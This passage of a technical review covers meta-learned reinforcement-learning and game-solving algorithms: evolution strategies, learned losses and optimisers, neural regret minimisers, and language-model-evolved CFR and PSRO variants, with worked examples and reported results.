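These methods suit games because the scores already include the effect of the opponent's learning. In Kim and colleagues' game, with the same settings as before, the agent earns $xy$ and the opponent earns $-xy$. If the outer loop tests starting points of 4.1 and 3.9 for $x$, the agent earns 2.478 and 2.440 respectively after both players have updated once, so the estimated slope is 0.19. This matches the full meta-gradient at $x = 4$, whereas the gradient that ignores the opponent's learning is 0.6. The outer loop computes this estimate without access to the opponent's payoffs, parameters or step size.

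*Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the usual setup for model-free shaping, which does not differentiate through the co-player's learning. The co-player updates after every episode, while the shaping agent changes its parameters only after a whole trial of many episodes. Because the shaping agent is scored on the whole trial, it can learn to accept low rewards early on if they train the co-player to behave better later. A truncated meta-gradient can miss this delayed benefit.

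The outer loop can treat the opponent as a black box, but it must be able to restart the opponent thousands of times. It also has to compare candidates fairly, because a mediocre rule can score well by drawing easy opponents. Randomly drawn tasks cause the same problem, so Houthooft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, tested each perturbation on four tasks and averaged the results. In a game, the outer loop can also run both perturbations in a pair against the same opponent.

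### Samples, noise and population size

If chance alone gives a lifetime's score a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope of 2.0 in the first example has a standard error of about 1.4. Averaging 32 such pairs reduces this to 0.25. Shrinking the perturbations from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the error ten times larger. Larger perturbations reduce the noise but average the fitness over a wider range of parameter values.

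With many meta-parameters, the estimate is noisy even if the scores are exact, because the estimator attributes each pair's whole score difference to every meta-parameter. If the fitness is roughly linear nearby, the typical error is $\sqrt{(d+1)/m}$ times the length of the true gradient, for $d$ meta-parameters and $m$ pairs. With 1,000 meta-parameters and 32 pairs, that ratio is 5.6. Doubling the population doubles the computation but reduces the error by less than a third. The search still makes progress because the errors partly cancel over hundreds of generations. Salimans and colleagues add that the number of parameters matters less than the difficulty of the underlying problem, since some parameters may be redundant.

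When used to train policies directly, evolution strategies (ES) matched the final performance of a standard policy-gradient method on most Atari games, but needed 3 to 10 times as much data. The work divides easily among machines because each worker has to send only its score. Using 1,440 workers, ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. In meta-learning, however, each score requires an entire training run.

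### Loss functions found by ES

Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss function, the quantity that an agent's gradient steps reduce. A neural network computes this loss from the agent's recent history. They ran 256 inner loops, each a full training run, in each of 5,000 generations, for a total of 1.28 million. In simulated robot tasks with varying physics or goals, agents using the evolved loss learned faster than agents using PPO, a popular hand-designed algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. In several of these tasks, the agents with the evolved loss did so without observing any reward, because the loss encoded what the tasks required.

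The evolved loss also worked for some tasks outside its training range. Houthooft and colleagues evolved it on a four-legged robot whose goals always lay to the right, and it could still train a new robot to reach goals on the left. An RL² agent with the same training kept walking the wrong way. But when training with the evolved loss continued well beyond the length used in the outer loop, performance declined and eventually collapsed. Starting some inner loops from partly trained policies fixed this.

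Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched a much narrower space. They kept the structure of PPO and learned only the drift function, a penalty on changes to the policy. They limited the search to penalties that meet a few simple conditions, which in theory guarantee steady improvement. They used ES to train the penalty on one robot task, Ant, with a population of 32 for 672 generations. These roughly 21,500 complete training runs took two days on four graphics processors.

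The result, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), was simple enough for them to plot and then approximate by hand. Let $\rho$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let the advantage $A$ measure how much better the action is than the policy's average. Their formula for the penalty is

$$f = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\ (\rho-1)A - 2\tanh((\rho-1)A/2)\big) & A \ge 0,\\ \max\big(0,\ A\log\rho - 0.6\tanh(A\log\rho/0.6)\big) & A < 0,\end{cases}$$

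and the agent maximises $\rho A - f$. For an action with advantage −1, this objective lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and resists any further fall, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor. Very large advantages, which may be estimation errors, receive less trust. Once an action's probability has doubled, the push to raise it further is weaker for an advantage of 4 than for an advantage of 1.

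Both LPO and the formula beat PPO on most of the robot tasks, although the search had used only one of those tasks and nobody retuned the settings. Lu, Kuba and colleagues also tried to learn a penalty from scratch, using five tasks and far more hardware. That version did much worse than LPO, which had started close to PPO, so a good part of LPO's success came from that hand-designed starting point.

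### OPEN, a learned optimiser

Most researchers use Adam, a hand-designed optimiser. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a small recurrent network called OPEN. For each parameter of the agent, OPEN receives the gradient, running averages of past gradients and the parameter's current value. Its other inputs are how far training has progressed, how deep the parameter lies in the network and how inactive the neuron it feeds into has become. The last input matters because an agent that accumulates inactive neurons loses the ability to learn new things.

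OPEN produces three numbers $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ for parameter $i$, which give the update

$$u_i = 0.001\, a_i\, e^{0.001\, b_i} + 0.001\, c_i\, \epsilon,$$

with fresh random noise $\epsilon$. The noise applies only to the policy, where it encourages exploration, and OPEN learns how much to add. After subtracting the average of all the updates, it subtracts the result from the parameters. ES trained OPEN on the agent's final return alone, which took 16 to 32 GPU-days for one task and about 60 for four tasks together.

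OPEN clearly beat every other optimiser on three of four simplified Atari games and roughly matched the best on the fourth game and on Ant. Agents trained with OPEN often did worse than others early on but overtook them later, which does not matter when only the final return counts. A version trained on all four games at once was the only learned optimiser to beat Adam overall. Its fitness was the average return relative to Adam's, so doubling Adam's score in one game outweighed slightly lower scores in two others. Similarly, when an outer loop averages over training partners, large gains against one type of partner can raise the average despite losses against the rest.

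OPEN also transferred well. After training only on small grid worlds, it nearly matched a specially tuned Adam on a much more complex survival game. Goldie, Lu and colleagues trained most of their optimisers only once and did not tune the population size or the other ES settings, because each run took so much compute, so it is unclear how much the results depend on these choices.

### Comparing the outer loops

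In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared five ways to obtain a learned algorithm. The first was to train a neural network, usually with ES but with meta-gradients for LPG. The second and third used distillation, training another network to imitate the first, either at the same size or with layers half as wide. The fourth fitted a symbolic formula to the first network's outputs. In the fifth, the language model o3-mini proposed new code after seeing how its earlier proposals had scored.

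They applied these methods to LPO, to OPEN with and without memory, and to a simpler optimiser that uses only gradient information. They trained these on Ant, on the four simplified Atari games, or on both in separate runs, and trained LPG on grid worlds. The unseen test tasks included other robots, pole balancing and the survival game.

| Learned algorithm | Best on training tasks | Best on unseen tasks |
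|---|---|---|
| LPO | ES and distillation, about level | Language model |
| Simple optimiser | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN without memory | ES or same-size distillation | ES or same-size distillation |
| OPEN with memory | ES | Language model |
| LPG | Not compared | Distillation of the meta-gradient version |

Training a network needed by far the most experience. Distillation needed no further play because it used artificial inputs, and the language model needed only tens of candidate algorithms. The language model's code was also the easiest to understand. But both the language model and the symbolic formulas failed badly on OPEN without memory, which has many unusual inputs. Goldie and colleagues concluded that a language model is a good choice when the algorithm has a few familiar inputs and a good starting point exists, and that training a network remains the most practical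 option for algorithms with many inputs.

The language model did well on unseen tasks partly because of its starting points. Its best replacement for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam and used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned separately for each test task. However, o3-mini dates from January 2025, and newer models might handle the unusual inputs better.

The comparison does not show whether ES or meta-gradients make the better outer loop, because no algorithm was trained with both. Goldie and colleagues cite *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) as evidence that evolution often finds better algorithms. They left out direct evolution of symbolic programs because of the computation it requires, noting that an earlier search for an optimiser had evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run. All the tasks had a single learner, so the ranking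 may not hold in games with other learners.

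## Meta-learned regret minimisers for finding equilibria

An outer loop can also search for learners that reach an equilibrium quickly. Many programs for poker and similar games compute equilibria with hand-designed, regret-based update rules. Since 2023, one group of researchers has trained neural networks to speed up such rules.

### Regret matching

Suppose a player chooses among several actions over many rounds and learns after each round what every action would have earned. Let $x_a^t$ be the reward of action $a$ in round $t$ and $\sigma_a^t$ the probability with which the player chose it. The regret of action $a$ after $T$ rounds is

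$$R_a^T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( x_a^t - \sum_b \sigma_b^t x_b^t \Big),$$

which is how much more the player would have earned by choosing $a$ every time. The largest of these numbers is the player's external regret. A learner is a regret minimiser if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds whatever the rewards are, so that it has almost no regret per round in the long run.

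Regret matching achieves this by playing each action in proportion to its positive regret. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the three actions earn 0, 4 and 0, the player's expected reward is 1, so the regrets change by −1, 3 and −1. The new totals are 2, 4 and −3, and the next probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. In a popular variant, RM⁺, the player resets negative totals to zero after each round. The third action would then have a total of 0 instead of −3 and could be played again as soon as it did well. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that this small change makes the method work much better in practice.

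### From low regret to equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, let player 1 earn $\bar u$ per round on average, so that player 2 earns $-\bar u$. Player 1's regret per round is the payoff of its best reply to player 2's average strategy, minus $\bar u$. Player 2's regret per round is the payoff of its best reply to player 1's average strategy, plus $\bar u$. Adding the two regrets cancels $\bar u$ and leaves the exploitability of the two average strategies. If each player's regret is 0.01 per round, the exploitability is at most 0.02. This bound holds for the average strategies even if the current strategies keep cycling.

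*Cautious Optimism* (2025) states a weaker result for general-sum games, where the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. If every player has low regret, the record of play approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error no larger than the highest regret per round of any player. In such an equilibrium, the players' moves may be correlated, as if they were following a shared signal, but no player could gain by committing in advance to one action while the others kept playing as recorded.

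Players can have no regret even when their average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, as a small game shows. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns a point if the numbers match, and player 2 earns a point if its number comes next after player 1's, with 1 following 3. If player 1 picks 1 and player 2 picks 3, both earn half a point. Suppose the players cycle through the six outcomes in which one of them wins a full point, spending equal time on each. Both earn 0.5 per round on average, and neither would have earned more by always picking the same number, so neither has any regret. Each player's average strategy is to pick all three numbers equally often, but two players who do this independently earn only about 0.39 each. Player 1 could then get 0.5 by always picking 1, so the average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

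Li and Huang (2026) prove in *When Are We Near Nash?* that for two players this loss of correlation accounts for the whole discrepancy. They measure the Nash gap, the most any one player could gain by switching strategy alone. Each player's possible gain equals the regret per round plus the difference between what the player earned during the run and what the average strategies would earn. In the example, this gain is 0 + 0.11.

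### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker players make several decisions in a row, and a complete strategy covers every situation that might arise. Three-player Leduc poker, a toy version with eight cards, has about $10^{472}$ deterministic strategies per player, far too many to keep a regret total for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead keeps a total for each action at each information state, which is everything a player knows when making a decision.

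In each iteration, the program calculates what every action at each decision point would earn on average under the players' current strategies. It multiplies these values by the probability that chance and the opponents bring the game to that decision point, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. The values are called "counterfactual" because the calculation supposes that the player was trying to get there. For example, suppose this probability is 0.1, raising would earn 4, folding would lose 1, and the player currently does each half the time. The player expects 1.5, so the regret for raising is $0.1 \times (4 - 1.5) = 0.25$ and the regret for folding is −0.25. The program adds these regrets to the running totals, applies regret matching separately at every information state, and starts the next iteration. At the end it returns the average strategy.

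Handling each decision separately is safe because of the bound

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{s} \max\Big(0,\ \max_a R_i^T(s,a)\Big),$$

where $R_i^T(s,a)$ is the counterfactual regret of action $a$ at information state $s$. If all the local totals grow slowly, so does player $i$'s regret for the whole game.

CFR⁺ resets negative cumulative regrets to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy. It essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 1,579 iterations. In the worst case, the regret per round of any such method falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, but in poker CFR⁺ comes closer to $1/T$. Another variant discounts old regrets using three parameters, and its designers found that the best values depended on the game. This gives people who need to solve many similar games a reason to tune the rule to them. Besides training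 networks, researchers have searched for CFR variants written as program code.

### Replacing the predictor with a network

In predictive regret matching, which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced in 2021, the player adds a guess $p^t$ about the coming round's regrets to its totals before choosing:

$$\sigma^t \propto \max\big(0,\ R^{t-1} + p^t\big).$$

If the player in the earlier example, with totals of 3, 1 and −2, predicts regrets of −1, 3 and −1, it plays its actions with probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 0 one round sooner and earns 2.67 in that round instead of 1. The usual prediction is that the last round's regrets will recur.

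Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues (2023), in *Learning not to Regret*, replaced this guess with the output of a recurrent network. Here a lifetime is one run of the solver on one game, and the meta-parameters are the network's weights. The outer loop draws games from a family, runs the solver on each for 64 rounds and follows a meta-gradient that lowers the final external regret. The gradient passes through the strategies, the predictions and the network's memory, but the outer loop treats the rewards as given. They called this method neural predictive regret matching (NPRM). They also trained a network that outputs the strategy directly, the neural online algorithm (NOA).

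NOA has no guarantee at all, whereas NPRM keeps the guarantee of predictive regret matching. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and let the network's last layer keep every prediction between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Each true regret lies within $2\Delta$ of zero, so no prediction can be wrong by more than $2\Delta+\alpha$. With $|A|$ actions, the standard bound for predictive regret matching then gives

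$$R^{T} \le \sqrt{2}\,\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert r^t - p^t \rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} \le (2\Delta+\alpha)\sqrt{2|A|\,T},$$

where $r^t$ is the vector of regrets in round $t$. The right-hand side grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so regret per round goes to zero. The argument uses nothing about the training or the family of games, and so it covers games unlike any the network has met.

The guarantee is weak over short runs. With three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and $\alpha = 4$, the guaranteed bound on regret falls below 0.1 per round only after 38,400 rounds. Predicting zero every time would reduce this to 9,600 rounds. The solver still converges if the network predicts badly, but it can be much slower.

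Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues tested the solvers on rock-paper-scissors with randomly altered payoffs and on the last betting round of no-limit Texas hold'em, with random public cards and random beliefs about the private cards. The poker games had about 62,000 information states. The solvers chose strategies only for the first decision, and a separate CFR⁺ solver computed the rest of the play. The table gives the average number of solving rounds each method needed in poker, with amounts scaled so that each player starts with 1 in the pot.

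| Target exploitability | Regret matching | Predictive regret matching | NOA | NPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 158 | 18 | 16 |
| 0.06 | 212 | 261 | 41 | 26 |
| 0.02 | 615 | 793 | 157 | 118 |

Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues summarise the gains as more than tenfold. Plain regret matching needed 20 times as many rounds as NPRM to reach the loosest target and about 5 times as many to reach the strictest. The gain in computing time was larger, since regret matching took about 26 minutes to reach the precision that NPRM reached in one. Training the network took two days, so at 25 minutes saved per game, it takes about 115 games to recover the training time.

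The ordinary predictor did worse than no prediction because the solvers faced an opponent that always played its best reply. Such an opponent can change its play abruptly, so the last round does little to predict the next. When trained only on rock-paper-scissors and tested on random 3×3 games, NOA became much worse, while NPRM kept improving and beat both hand-designed methods.

### Training both players

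Most equilibrium solvers use self-play, in which regret minimisers control all the players. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) explains why the earlier objective fails in self-play. If the outer loop treats the rewards as given, its gradient points towards the best reply to the opponent's current strategy. When both players follow such gradients in rock-paper-scissors, they cycle through rock, paper and scissors, and move away from the equilibrium unless they start at it.

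For each player, information state and round, the new objective takes the largest regret from that round alone, then sums these values. Its gradient also passes through the rewards, so it includes the effect of one player's strategy on the other's payoffs, which the 2023 version left out. In a zero-sum game where each player moves once, the players' actual payoffs cancel, and each round's sum equals the exploitability of the current strategies.

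Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues also considered using accumulated regret as the objective, but this can move a player away from equilibrium. Suppose a player in matching pennies chose heads with probability 1 in round 1 and 1/3 in round 2. To move towards the equilibrium, it should play heads more often in round 2. But it has played heads too often in total, so playing even fewer heads would improve the accumulated objective. The new objective avoids this by evaluating each round separately.

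The new network also combines information from all the information states, whereas CFR handles each one locally. Neural predictive CFR (NPCFR), the solver based on NPRM, was trained on runs of 32 rounds. In a smaller version of the poker game, with about 25,000 information states, it reached an exploitability of 0.05 in 44 rounds. CFR⁺, the best hand-designed method, needed 54, and plain CFR needed 162. NOA had not reached that level after 512 rounds.

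This is a much smaller advantage than in the first study, and each round took roughly 30 milliseconds instead of 10, so NPCFR was slower overall in this test. It becomes competitive when each round also involves a slow calculation, such as a large network's estimate of how the rest of the game will go. On these figures, NPCFR would break even with CFR⁺ if that calculation took about 80 milliseconds per round. On unfamiliar 3×3 games it still converged, but this time more slowly than the hand-designed methods.

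Surprisingly, the network's predictions of the next regrets were not accurate. Many different predictions lead to the same strategy, and the outer loop scores only the regret from playing that strategy. Training therefore selected for predictions that led to low regret, whether or not they were accurate.

### Penalising correlation in general-sum games

The same framework can serve other objectives. A coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves are independent is also a Nash equilibrium, so Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, trained NPCFR to reduce correlation. Their objective compares two distributions over the ways the game can end. One, $d$, is the average of what happened during the run. The other, $\mu$, is what would happen if each player independently used its average strategy. The penalty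 is

$$I = \sum_z d(z) \log \frac{d(z)}{\mu(z)},$$

where $z$ runs over the possible endings. For two players this is the mutual information between their strategies, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. In the number-picking game, the chasing players spend 1/6 of the time on each of six outcomes, while independent play gives all nine outcomes probability 1/9. The penalty is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

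Because the predictions stay bounded, the solver is guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium in any game. Training only encourages low correlation, and only in games like those it was trained on. Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues link the two with the bound

$$\text{Nash gap} \le O(1/\sqrt{T}) + 2M\sqrt{2I},$$

where $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. The bound is loose. In the number-picking game its second term is 1.8, although the true gap is 0.11, and on a two-player poker benchmark Li and Huang found that even a tighter version was typically about 1,300 times the true gap.

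The bound can fail with three players, as another example from Li and Huang shows. Player 1 can stay out, which ends the game with a payoff of 0 for everyone, or enter and earn 1 if players 2 and 3 then choose different bits. Player 1 stays out for two rounds, while the strategies of players 2 and 3 are both to choose 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. The game always ends in the same way, so the measured correlation is zero, and nobody has any regret. But the average strategies of players 2 and 3 are independent coin flips, so player 1 would earn 0.5 on average by entering against them.

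The first experiments used the number-picking game with the consolation payoff drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. NPCFR⁺, the variant with the CFR⁺ changes, came within $10^{-5}$ of a Nash equilibrium in all 64 sampled games. The best hand-designed method came that close in 25% of them, although two hand-designed methods came within 0.001 in every game. In two-player Leduc poker, altered so that tied players get back only part of their bets, NPCFR⁺ came within $10^{-5}$ in 96% of games and the best hand-designed method in 16%. In three-player Leduc, the smallest gaps were 0.001 for NPCFR⁺ and 0.004 for the hand-designed methods. When Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues made the consolation payoff negative, which it had never been in training, NPCFR⁺ no longer reached a Nash equilibrium.

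These figures are the lowest gaps among about 15 to 19 checkpoints in each run. Finding the lowest gap requires computing the gap at every checkpoint, and the strategy at the end of a run can be considerably worse. In the altered Leduc games, the trained and hand-designed solvers had similar gaps when averaged over all games.

Li and Huang repeated the Leduc tests with stronger hand-designed methods. They ran sixteen solvers on each game and chose which result to return using a bound calculated from the solvers' running totals. This solved 89% of 64 games to within $10^{-5}$, then 92% and 89% of two fresh sets. The best single solver reached 80% when scored, like NPCFR⁺, by its lowest gap. NPCFR⁺ remains ahead of any single hand-designed solver, but its lead is much smaller than the earlier 96% to 16%, and the samples of games differ. It has no lead in three-player Leduc, where a hand-designed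 solver reached a gap of about $10^{-6}$, several hundred times smaller than that of NPCFR⁺. Hand-designed methods are also still changing, and *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) describes a new one that halves the usual prediction.

### What a search for equilibria rewards

In self-play, an outer loop of this kind scores a rule by the sum of both players' regrets, so a rule gains nothing by raising one player's payoff at the other's expense. The equilibrium strategy it finds may fail to exploit a weak opponent. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the pattern could win every round with paper.

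To keep its regret low, a regret minimiser that keeps learning during play must do nearly as well as the best fixed action would have done against the opponent's moves. Regret is a poor guide against an opponent that reacts, because the calculation treats those moves as fixed, as a naive learner does. If a player cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player earns 300. Constant defection would have earned 500 against the same moves, so the player has a regret of 200, even though tit-for-tat would have answered defection with defection. If the player applies regret matching round by round, it will turn to defection, earn about 1 point a round and have no regret.

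A small Nash gap also doesn't mean that the players do well. In the number-picking game with a consolation payoff of 0.5, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 0.4, but the chasing players earn 0.5 each. An outer loop that penalises correlation therefore selects solvers whose solution is worse for both players in this game. The penalty would also count against two drivers in chicken who take turns swerving. On the scale used earlier, they average 2.5 points each, compared with 2 in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

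Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues suggest that a future objective could reward the players' total payoff instead, so that the solver searches for the coarse correlated equilibrium that is best for the players as a group. This could preserve turn-taking in chicken, but it could not produce lasting cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the solver treats as a series of separate rounds. Defection always gives a player a higher payoff in such a round, so mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The guarantee that makes these solvers reliable therefore forces them towards mutual defection.

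## Evolving learning algorithms as program code

The hand-designed equilibrium solvers described above are short programs that often differ by only a line or two, such as the line in CFR⁺ that resets negative totals. An outer loop can search for such changes by editing the code. People can then read the resulting algorithm and test its parts separately, which is much harder with a neural rule such as LPG.

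### Mutating programs with a language model

Learning algorithms can be evolved as program code with a genetic algorithm that scores each candidate program on a few test games. Mutating a parent program is the hard part, because the pieces of a training procedure depend on one another, so most random edits break it.

*Neural Auto-Curricula* (2021) and *AutoCFR* (2022) had already automated the design of multi-agent algorithms without such help, the first for two-player zero-sum games and the second for CFR. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work in this area often searched a fairly narrow space or relied on neural networks that are hard to interpret. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, makes the edits.

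Each prompt contained the parent program, some earlier high-scoring programs, and an instruction to replace short chunks of the parent's code. Part of the wording varied at random. A quarter of the prompts asked for a change that combined the strengths of the earlier programs, and another quarter asked for something unconventional. One prompt in five also included an instruction to simplify the code instead of adding to it.

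### The editable parts of CFR

Li and colleagues kept CFR's way of working through the game and let the model rewrite three parts of the algorithm:

- how regrets accumulate at each information state
- how the accumulated regrets determine the next strategy
- how the program averages its strategies over the run

Each part could store information between iterations, so an evolved program could react to how the run was going. The search started from CFR⁺.

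To score a program, Li and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations on four small games and measured the exploitability of its final strategies. The games were three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. Each program received one score per game and a fifth for the average. AlphaEvolve chose each parent using one of these five scores, picked at random, so a program that did very well in only one game could still be chosen.

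The final choice of algorithm depended only on average exploitability across games, which gives some games much more influence than others. If a program's exploitability is 0.01 in one game and 0.0001 in another, halving the first improves the average a hundred times as much as halving the second.

### How VAD-CFR works

The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR). Before adding a new regret $r^t(a)$ to the running total for action $a$, it shrinks the old total:

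$$R^t(a) = \max\big(-20,\; d\,R^{t-1}(a) + b\,r^t(a)\big), \qquad d = \frac{t^{k}}{t^{k}+1}.$$

The factor $b$ is 1.1 for positive regrets and 1 for all others. The exponent $k$ is $1.5 - 0.5v$ if the old total is positive or zero and $-0.1 - 0.5v$ if it is negative. The volatility $v$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when recent regrets have been large.

At iteration 100, with volatility near zero, the program keeps 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one. If an action has a total of −2 and a new regret of 1, its total therefore ends up slightly above zero, and the player can choose it again. In plain CFR its total would be −1. At maximum volatility, the program keeps 99% of a positive total and 6% of a negative one.

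VAD-CFR chooses its next strategy by counting the latest regrets a second time, as a forecast of the next ones. This resembles predictive regret matching, except that the forecast's weight falls from full at the start to half after 100 iterations and about a tenth after 1,000, with a further reduction when volatility is high. VAD-CFR then raises the positive results to the power 1.5 and converts them into probabilities, so actions with values of 4 and 1 get probabilities in the ratio 8 to 1.

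The most unusual part of VAD-CFR is its averaging rule, which leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy, although the algorithm still learns during them. After that, an iteration's weight grows roughly with the square of its number, or faster.

Li and colleagues compared VAD-CFR with hand-designed CFR methods on 18 games, including the four used in the search. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of them. In three-player Leduc poker, its exploitability fell below 0.001, while most of the other methods levelled off higher. In Liar's Dice with six-sided dice, it only roughly matched Discounted CFR, which discounts old regrets. Several of the test games are larger versions of the training games, so good results on them show that the algorithm copes with more cards or players but are weaker evidence of how it would perform on unrelated games.

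### Which parts matter

The first version of the paper reported that VAD-CFR matched or beat the best existing method on 10 of 11 games, the exception being four-player Kuhn poker. It explained the new mechanisms by plausible reasoning. For example, volatility tracking was supposed to help the algorithm forget its history faster while strategies were still changing a lot.

For the revised version, Li and colleagues added more games and ran ablations, which remove parts of an algorithm to measure how much worse it performs without them. The algorithm's performance came from the delay before averaging, the different treatment of positive and negative totals, and the forecast. Volatility tracking, which gives the algorithm its name, mostly overfitted to the training games.

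One possible reason, judging from the code, is that VAD-CFR compares the size of recent regrets with a fixed number, so its strategies change if every payoff in a game doubles. Regret matching would play the same strategies, because all the regrets would double too. A setting that suits the payoffs of four training games may be wrong for a game with larger or smaller payoffs.

A rough calculation also shows why the delay could matter. If an algorithm weights each iteration by the square of its number and runs for 1,000 iterations, the first 500 get an eighth of the total weight in the average. If the early strategies are exploitable by 0.01, they could add more than 0.001 to the final exploitability, which is a lot when the methods being compared have exploitabilities around that level.

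However, the value of the delay depends on the length of the run. Stopping VAD-CFR after 400 iterations would leave no average strategy to use, and in a run of 10,000 iterations the delay would affect only the first 5%. Gemini's prompt did not mention the 1,000-iteration limit, but the outer loop scored every program after 1,000 iterations. It therefore favoured delays that worked well for runs of that length, and good strategies earlier in the run did not improve a program's score.

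All three useful mechanisms have hand-designed predecessors. Discounted CFR already treated positive and negative totals differently, predictive methods used forecasts, and researchers had studied warm starts for CFR. The search found a good combination and good settings. An early trial with slightly different training games produced another program, AOD-CFR, which also discounts positive and negative totals differently and extrapolates from recent changes in regret, but does not track volatility or delay averaging. Two searches produced similar ideas, which is some evidence that the ideas are useful. But VAD-CFR came from a single search run, so it is unclear how often the same search would find something as good.

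Li and colleagues also distilled VAD-CFR into a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR. Distilling evolved code separates the mechanisms that contribute to performance from those that happened to survive selection. The simpler program is easier to analyse and has fewer settings that could be specific to the training games.

### PSRO, a growing population of strategies

CFR visits every information state, which is impractical in very large games. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead build up a small population of complete strategies. In each round, the program

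1. calculates the payoffs when the strategies in the population play one another,
2. uses a meta-solver to choose a probability for each strategy, which gives a mixed opponent,
3. finds a best response to that opponent, often by reinforcement learning, and
4. adds the best response to the population.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the choice of meta-solver matters. If the population starts with rock, the best response is paper. A meta-solver that computes a Nash equilibrium of the game between rock and paper then puts all the probability on paper, so the next best response is scissors, and the population contains all three strategies. A uniform meta-solver gives rock and paper half each. Against that mixture, paper earns 0.5 and scissors earns 0, so the program adds paper again in that round instead of a new strategy. In other games, uniform mixing can work better because new strategies face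 more varied opponents.

PSRO also needs a second meta-solver to combine the population into the final strategy. Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to rewrite both solvers, starting from uniform mixing, and scored the results by exploitability after 100 rounds on the same four training games. They computed payoffs and best responses exactly, which removes randomness from the scores but doesn't show how well the evolved solvers work when the best responses are imperfectly trained networks. Lee and colleagues used PSRO-style exploiters in their search for update rules that shape opponents.

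### SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO

The evolved algorithm, Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret PSRO (SHOR-PSRO), chooses the training opponent by blending two mixtures:

$$\sigma = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_{\text{regret}} + \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{best}}.$$

The first mixture comes from a form of regret matching. The second puts most of its probability on the strategies with the highest current payoffs. $\lambda$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05 over the first 75 rounds. If regret matching gives two strategies half each and the second mixture puts everything on the better one, the blend is 65% to 35% at first and 52.5% to 47.5% later. SHOR-PSRO also adds a small bonus to the payoffs of strategies that currently have low probability, which makes the early training opponents more varied. This bonus also shrinks over time.

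For the final strategy, the program keeps $\lambda$ at 0.01, drops the bonus and runs many more solving steps. The outer loop changed both solvers and scored them together, so a lower exploitability can come from a better population or from a better mixture of the same population.

In the first version of the paper, SHOR-PSRO matched or beat the best existing meta-solvers on 8 of 11 games. In the revised version, Li and colleagues also tested it on games with random payoffs, three to five players, and 20 to 100 actions per player. They sampled 1,000 games for each combination of sizes they tested. SHOR-PSRO ended with lower exploitability than all the established solvers at every size. The established solvers usually stopped improving before the halfway point, whereas SHOR-PSRO continued to improve. Results were similar for normally and uniformly distributed payoffs.

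The same test included PM-PSRO, a distilled meta-solver that accumulates payoffs after projecting them onto the directions in which a mixture can change. Because probabilities must sum to 1, this means subtracting the average payoff, so payoffs of 3, 1 and −1 become 2, 0 and −2. PM-PSRO started more slowly than SHOR-PSRO because the signal takes several rounds to build up. By the middle of the run, it had matched or overtaken SHOR-PSRO in several of the larger games, so much of the evolved solver's complexity was unnecessary in those games.

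### Best responses written as code

A language model can also write the strategies that PSRO adds. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual neural network with a Python program that the model wrote in response to the current opponents. In the simplest refinement method, the model revised any program that lost to the current mixture of opponent strategies.

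The programs played repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots from old programming competitions and earned 160 on average, while PSRO with neural networks lost 109. In repeated Leduc poker, where AlphaEvolve improved each program, the resulting program earned 49.3 against a small pool of test opponents, compared with 39.8 for a CFR⁺ strategy. The evolved program adjusted its betting to passive opponents, which won it more from weak players but made it slightly easier to exploit, with an approximate exploitability of 4.4 compared with 0 for CFR⁺.

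### Evolving update rules for a single learner

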